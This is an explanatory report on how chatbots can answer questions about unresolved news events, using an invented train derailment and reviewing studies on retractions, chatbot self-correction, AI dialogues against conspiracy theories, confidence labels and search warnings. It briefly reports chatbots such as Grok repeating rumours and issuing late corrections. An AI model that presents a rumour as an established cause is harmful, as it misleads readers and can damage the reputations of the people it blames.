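In the first row, the reader ends up more suspicious than at the start without having made a mistake. A railway company has an interest in how people explain its accidents, so a reader might sensibly place its statement in that row and a finding by independent investigators in the last one.

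The argument is weaker when the first report comes from a chatbot that has only repeated a rumour. The reader may have already seen the rumour, and repeating it adds no evidence, so the correct value of *R* is 1. A reader who doesn't know where the chatbot got its explanation can't tell that it adds no evidence, and may reasonably choose a higher value.

The experiments only partly support the argument. When Hey and colleagues told people about the sources in advance, the two sources' credibility had effects of similar size in opposite directions, roughly as the formula predicts. But participants did not use that information when it arrived late, and a careful reasoner would have.

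Connor Desai and Reimers also found that explaining why a false report appeared did not make its correction more effective. In their first experiment, 365 people read the warehouse story as a series of posts from a fictional news outlet. One group saw no correction, one saw a plain correction, and two saw a correction with an explanation, which called the false report a mistake for one group and a lie for the other. All three corrections reduced references to paint and gas by similar amounts, even though someone who learns that a report was a lie has no reason to give it further weight. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, gave the same result. A chatbot that explains how it came to repeat a false rumour may therefore do no better at undoing the belief than one that only withdraws it.

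### People who are wrongly accused

A premature conclusion about a derailment can blame a person, such as the last engineer to inspect the track. Evidence is mixed on whether an accusation still harms a person's reputation after it is retracted. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, ran three experiments in which people read 27 statements about a man named John. Most were dull, but one was damaging, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read an explicit retraction. The retraction completely repaired John's reputation in two experiments, but some of the damage remained in the third.

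Mickelberg and colleagues review earlier studies that suggest when a claim continues to do damage after it is withdrawn. A withdrawn claim that a politician had taken money from a convicted felon still hurt the politician among supporters of the opposing party. A withdrawn diagnosis of schizophrenia or severe depression also kept affecting how people judged a patient. In both cases, the claim may have matched something people already believed about the group the person belonged to.

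John had no such group. Unlike his supposed affair, an accusation against the track engineer would explain an accident, so it is more like the gas cylinders in the warehouse. John's case therefore does not show that an innocent engineer would recover fully.

In all these experiments, the researchers showed participants the retraction. Outside experiments, readers often don't see one, and many of the people who saw the accusation in the Kirk case probably missed Grok's correction because it came so late.

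### The gap that nobody can fill yet

The most reliable way to correct an explanation is to offer another one. In the warehouse experiment, some participants read in message 14 that the fire was probably arson. Connor Desai and Reimers ran two versions with this message, and in both, people who read it mentioned the paint and gas significantly less than people who saw no correction. A correction without the message significantly reduced these mentions in only one version. According to Hey and colleagues, an alternative explanation weakens the continued influence effect but often does not remove it.

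According to the model-updating account, this works because arson replaces the gas cylinders as the cause, so readers can give up the false cause and still have an explanation for the fire.

While an event is unresolved, there is no confirmed cause to replace the first explanation. After a derailment, the police may rule out sabotage within a week, while investigators need six months to find the broken rail. Until then, the best correction anyone can honestly give is that it was not sabotage, and corrections that rule out one cause without supplying another work least well.

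A chatbot could easily tell the reader that the police have ruled out sabotage and that a broken rail caused the derailment. This would probably shift the reader's belief more than saying only that sabotage has been ruled out. But if nobody has examined the rail, the chatbot has replaced one premature conclusion with another, and the reader will need a second correction if the rail turns out to be sound. Giving several possible causes, labelled as possibilities, might be a safer way to replace the sabotage explanation. The warehouse experiments did not test this, since they used a single alternative cause.

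### Answers that stay as they were

A newspaper can update an online article when the facts change, and a reader who returns to it will see the new version. A chatbot's answer stays in the conversation as written. Asking again may produce a better answer, but a person who thinks the question is settled has little reason to ask.

A screenshot of a chatbot's answer can keep spreading after the chatbot gives a better one, because the image does not change. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) describes posts made after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. A post on X that used an answer from Grok to support an "inside job" theory received more than 428,000 views. Three other accounts posted identical screenshots in which Meta's chatbot reported finding nothing about an assassination attempt, and they accused it of censorship.

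Chatbots can correct themselves within a conversation, and *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, June 2026) tested how people respond. Its 120 participants made small talk with a friendly chatbot named Drew, which then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, they received a correction from a web page, from Drew, or from an "expert" chatbot named Dr. Kerry.

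All three corrections reduced belief by similar amounts, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, but they affected Drew's reputation differently.

| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Participants often took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. One said that "misinformation on a small scale makes the bot feel more real". This gives companies a reason to let their chatbots admit mistakes. The result is mixed for readers, because Drew lost less trust over the same error when it admitted the error itself, and the experiment did not show that Drew had become more accurate.

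The study provides little evidence about how long a corrected belief stays corrected. The error and the correction came within about 15 minutes of each other. Participants also rated the false statement directly, whereas the warehouse experiment tests whether people still rely on a false cause in their later reasoning. Sen and Lee also knew the truth about spinach. A chatbot that blamed sabotage two hours after the derailment would have to contact the reader days or months later to correct its answer, and for much of that time it could say only that the answer had gone beyond the evidence.

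### Talking people out of a belief

Chatbots can also weaken beliefs that people acquired elsewhere. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts to correct such theories had usually reduced belief much less.

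In November 2026, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), by the same researchers, reported why the conversation works. They ran two experiments with 2,193 people in total and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows part of the first experiment.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
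|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one, although the experiment could have missed modest differences between the others. Without facts, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which changed people's minds much less. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant's own theory had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. People who trusted AI more were somewhat more persuaded, but people who trusted it little also changed their minds.

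These results are encouraging for correcting old conspiracy theories, because the evidence against them is plentiful. If someone thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave, the AI can point out that a rod held it up. Two hours after the derailment, the AI has no equivalent fact to refute the sabotage rumour. It could say that sabotage is rare and that the rumour has no named source, which should make an overconfident reader less sure but cannot show that the rumour is false.

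*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment that took place while a story was still developing. Researchers recruited 789 US adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with an AI reduced such beliefs compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet. The effect was 0.38 standard deviations, less than half the 0.88 that Costello and colleagues found in their second experiment, though the two studies differed in many ways.

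An analysis of the conversations suggested that the AI succeeded by encouraging critical thinking and caution as well as by rebutting claims. This matters for unresolved events because a chatbot can recommend caution before the facts are known. But the researchers did not test whether caution was enough without facts, and when Costello and colleagues removed both facts and reasoning, most of the effect disappeared.

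The AI in these experiments also had instructions to lower people's confidence in a belief, which is the wrong goal when the belief might be true. If the chance of sabotage is 10%, as in the invented example, a reader who is 80% sure of it should become much less sure, but a reader who is 10% sure should not change their mind.

Evidence conflicts on whether such conversations help people judge the next rumour. Two months after the study of the Trump shooting, people who had talked to the AI about it were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about a second attempt on his life. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found no such benefit. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or fake, discussed them with an AI and then judged new ones alone. Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points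 when they had the AI's help, but their accuracy alone on new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes.

Everyone in that study used the AI, so boredom or fatigue could explain some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had talked to the AI, did not fall significantly. Spotting a fabricated picture is also a different skill from doubting a conspiracy theory. Rani and colleagues had removed the six items that their system got wrong in advance testing, so participants practised only on items it had got right. Researchers could not screen a chatbot's answers that way for a derailment whose cause is still unknown.

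## Ways of answering that keep the question open

Two hours after the derailment, a chatbot has to tell the reader something useful without suggesting a cause. The sorted answer introduced earlier does this by separating established facts, claims and unknowns. It could also give the time at which it was accurate and what would settle the question. Other designs use confidence labels, reports sorted by plausibility, or notices that a story is changing. Researchers have tested parts of these designs on readers, but mostly with questions whose answers were already known.

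### Separating facts, claims and gaps

After an attack or a crash, many newsrooms publish an article headed "What we know and what we don't know" and update it as facts emerge. A chatbot could easily copy this format, but deciding which claims count as known would be harder. That requires keeping track of who said what, and chatbots often drop attributions when they summarise.

None of the experiments described so far gave readers an article in this format, so the evidence for it comes from tests of its parts. The closest test used the impersonal hedge "It's not clear, but it seems like", which made people less likely to agree with the answers it introduced. Unlike the sorted answer, though, those answers still suggested a conclusion.

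Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) argue in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* that the type of uncertainty also matters. In the health research they discuss, people who admitted a gap in knowledge usually kept their audience's trust and sometimes gained more. Audiences reacted worse to disagreement; conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer, for example, reduced trust in scientists. "Some say it was sabotage, but others disagree" would be a poor way to describe the derailment because it presents a gap in knowledge as a dispute and makes anonymous posts sound like one side of an expert debate. Their paper is a commentary rather than a systematic review, and it deals mainly with trust, not with whether people reach well-founded beliefs.

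An answer's caution also has to remain when people repeat it. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a similar test with 312 press releases about health research from nine British press offices. They randomly assigned each release one of two changes, both or neither. One change matched the main claims to the evidence. For example, if a study had found only a link between wine and cancer, the claim would be that wine "may" increase cancer risk. The other change added a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. Press offices could reject either change. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories based on the releases.

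The random comparison showed only a small benefit. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to adjust the claims and 52% when they had not. Many of the other press releases were already cautious, which made any effect hard to detect. The differences were larger when the researchers grouped the releases by what they actually said:

| What the press release contained | News stories that did the same, if the release did | News stories that did so, if the release did not |
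|---|---|---|
| Claims that matched the evidence | 60% (headlines) | 32% (headlines) |
| A statement about cause and effect | 20% | 0% |

These groups were not random, so other differences between the releases may explain part of the gap. Still, four in five stories left out the separate statement even when journalists had it, which is a reason to state the uncertainty in the main sentence. Someone who repeats "Sabotage caused the derailment. Officials have not confirmed this" can easily drop the second sentence, whereas "Nobody has established why the train derailed" has no separate caveat to drop.

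### Confidence labels

A label beside an answer could warn readers without making the text longer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, surveyed 1,000 American AI users and then tested several designs on another 5,151. Each participant in the experiment saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug.

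Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a high or low confidence rating, shown as a small label, a speech bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Another group saw icons for the answer's sources. The last group saw those icons with either a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a warning that few sources gave the same advice.

The confidence ratings had little effect. On a five-point scale, participants scored the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They trusted answers with confidence labels or source icons slightly more than answers with percentages, but not reliably more than answers with no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust in the chatbot.

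After the derailment, nobody can tell readers whether an explanation was right, so even a small first impression could last for months. The effect might also be larger in ordinary use, because participants in the experiment saw only one screenshot and had no decision to make.

Another problem was that interviewees disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

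Confidence labels are especially awkward for unresolved events. "High confidence" would be a fair rating for the sorted answer, since a chatbot can have good grounds for saying that nobody knows the cause. But a reader who notices only the label and the word "sabotage" could conclude that sabotage is the known cause. Rating each sentence would help, and one interviewee suggested marking the parts of an answer that needed checking. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance on AI but also led people to reject more correct answers.

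Interviewees also liked designs that showed the exact source passage supporting a claim. This may suit breaking news better than a percentage, because a chatbot can quote what the police said about the derailment without estimating any probabilities.

### Sorting reports by plausibility

Emergency teams face a similar problem when thousands of people post about a disaster. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rates each post's *plausibility* from 1 to 5, based on how well the post fits independent US Geological Survey estimates of an earthquake's impact. The model also rates its *confidence* in that score from 0 to 100. It rates each post three times, and the system averages the results, then sorts the posts into four groups with a separate report for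 each.

| Plausibility | Confidence | Suggested use in the first hours |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Brief the response team |
| High | Low | Monitor or check, as with early reports of bridge damage |
| Low | High | Look for a rumour or an unusual local event |
| Low | Low | Set aside for now |

The researchers tried the system on six earthquakes. Their results list 28,681 posts, although the paper's summary gives a total of over 200,000. The model rated posts differently from one another, but it gave many of its judgements the maximum confidence of 100. In several cases the four reports differed noticeably in content. Douglas and colleagues did not measure whether the ratings were accurate or ask emergency staff to try the reports, so the study does not show whether the design is useful.

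A system that rates claims by plausibility would need care after a derailment, because a plausible claim may have no evidence behind it. The system might rate an invented report of a broken rail highly because broken rails are a familiar cause, and rate a true report of sabotage low because sabotage is rare. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing a high-rise building in Bangkok that collapsed in the March 2025 Myanmar earthquake while the rest of the city had little structural damage. A system that relied on regional estimates might have judged reports of the collapse implausible.

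The researchers intend their reports for analysts who will check them, but someone who asks a chatbot about the news usually has no analyst to help. A chatbot could still borrow the idea of judging the claim and its support separately. "Sabotage is rare, and the only sources so far are anonymous posts" gives the reader more information than a single rating of "low confidence".

### Notices that a story is changing

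A notice at the top of a page can warn readers before they see any claim. In 2021, Google introduced one for searches on fast-moving topics that did not yet have coverage from a range of sources. It begins, "It looks like these results are changing quickly", and explains that reliable sources can take time to add information. Google suggested that it might be better to check back later.

The notice may be hard to find. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 1.4 million searches that social media users had encouraged others to try. The researchers ran all of them in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The notice appeared for two searches in each of the first two rounds and ten in the third. Many of the stories would have been old when the researchers ran the searches, so these figures don't show how often the notice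 appears on breaking news.

One Google banner warned that search results might not be reliable. In checks about four hours apart, an average of 3.2% of the searches that showed the banner had lost it by the next check. By September 2024 the banner had disappeared from all the searches, although the quality of the results had hardly changed. Inconsistent warnings could do harm if readers take a missing warning as a sign that the results are reliable.

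Robertson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that warnings generally help people judge poor or biased search results, but that warnings about sources with unknown reputations may slightly reduce trust in accurate sources. Such a warning might reduce trust in a small local news site just when it is the only outlet with a reporter at the derailment.

This audit covered ordinary search results, and the researchers call for similar studies of search engines that use language models. Google goes further than a notice for some breaking stories and turns off its AI Overviews. A chatbot could instead place a notice above its answer, but "this story is changing" would not tell readers which facts are missing, such as an injury count that might change within the hour or a cause that might stay unknown for months.

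### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. One of the new version's five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

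That is a sensible rule, but a model could follow it and still overstate what anyone knows about the derailment, because a much-repeated rumour can make the model more certain. The model would also have to consider whether the pages repeating the rumour contained any evidence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for this kind of judgement, explaining that models need to handle situations that their instructions do not explicitly address.

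OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. If users prefer confident answers, as human raters have tended to, a model might hedge less. But under the new version, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand and decide for themselves, which is a reason to show them where a claim came from.

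Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Questions about unresolved events are difficult because the user wants an explanation that an honest reply can't give.

Written guidance also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick quotes OpenAI acknowledging that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the document.

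Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's equivalent document, a constitution for Claude, as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The Claude system prompt described earlier is more specific about current events, but it covers only information the model may lack. For the derailment, the model's answer also has to allow for the possibility that other people may not know the cause either.

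### The cost of refusals and long caveats

A chatbot could avoid naming a false cause by refusing to discuss the derailment, but the reader might then look for answers on social media, where the sabotage rumour is spreading. Searching the web has risks too. Robertson and colleagues cite research in which using search engines increased belief in misinformation. That finding doesn't show that refusals leave people worse informed overall, because some readers would find a good news report.

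If a chatbot surrounded every sentence with caveats, readers might skip them. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted that they don't always check sources, and one said that being in a rush was enough to stop them. The labels had little effect in the experiment, even though participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the screenshot. Someone who glances at an answer on a phone may pay even less attention to a paragraph of warnings.

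Caution need not drive an audience away. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, 55% of press releases received news coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to match the claims to the evidence. When the researchers suggested adding a statement about cause and effect, 53% received coverage, compared with 56% when they did not. Journalists made those choices, and they may have different reasons from chatbot users for preferring a strong claim.

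Admitting uncertainty early may protect trust later. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people read a statement about how well a Covid-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it was less effective than stated. Their trust in the government representative who made the statement generally fell, but it fell less if the statement had expressed uncertainty. Similarly, a chatbot that says on the first day that the cause is unknown will have less to correct later.

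Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether trust changes when people hear about uncertainty repeatedly. Someone who asks a chatbot about the derailment every week might get the same "not yet" for six months. They might come to value the chatbot's restraint, or give up and accept an explanation from somewhere else.

### Rewriting the derailment answer

The first change is to replace the confident list of causes with a statement about the evidence:

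> Nobody has established yet why the train derailed.

This wording answers the question directly and keeps the caution in the main sentence. But it claims quite a lot, since a chatbot can't know everything the police know. The chatbot should link to a statement from investigators that they are still looking for the cause. If it can't find one, "Officials have not announced a cause" is safer, although some readers may suspect that officials are hiding something.

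The answer then needs a time and the confirmed facts:

> As of 2.10 pm on 5 June, nobody has established why the train derailed. Emergency services have confirmed injuries among passengers.

The earlier sorted answer said the train had derailed "about two hours ago", which would be wrong by the evening. A date and clock time would still make sense in a saved conversation or screenshot. The sentence about injuries gives the reader information that a refusal would not.

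Next comes a note of what could settle the question:

> As of 2.10 pm on 5 June, nobody has established why the train derailed. Emergency services have confirmed injuries among passengers. Investigators still have to examine the track and the train's data recorder, so early reports may change.

This helps the reader recognise real progress, such as a finding from the data recorder, which is stronger evidence than another post about sabotage. It also prepares them for a different answer later. Gretton and Mastroianni report that telling people in advance to expect changes in Covid-19 guidance could reduce the damage those changes did to experts' credibility.

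The answer is now just under 40 words long and leaves out the rumour. Someone who asks only why the train derailed may not have heard about sabotage, and even a careful mention could make them suspect it. But readers who have heard the rumour then get no help in judging it. If nearly everyone following the story has seen the rumour, a chatbot should probably address it.

A chatbot should certainly address it when the user asks, "Who sabotaged the train?" The answer then has to start with the assumption in the question:

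> Nobody has established that the train was sabotaged. The claim comes from anonymous social media posts, and neither the police nor the railway had confirmed it by 2.10 pm on 5 June. Broken rails, excessive speed, mechanical faults and other problems can also derail trains, and investigators have not yet said what caused this derailment.

The chatbot should avoid "It was not sabotage", because nobody has shown that either. "There is no evidence of sabotage" is also risky, since the police may have evidence they have not released. The answer gives the source of the claim early because a late warning about credibility may not change the reader's first impression. It names specific alternatives to sabotage and includes "other causes" as a catch-all. It doesn't explain how somebody could sabotage a track, because that detail would make the rumour easier to picture without adding evidence.

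If the police rule out sabotage a week later, the answer should change again:

> On 12 June, the police said that they had found no sign of sabotage. Investigators have not yet established why the train derailed.

The police announcement now comes first because it is the new fact. The chatbot no longer needs to mention the anonymous posts, and it still has no grounds for naming a broken rail as the cause.
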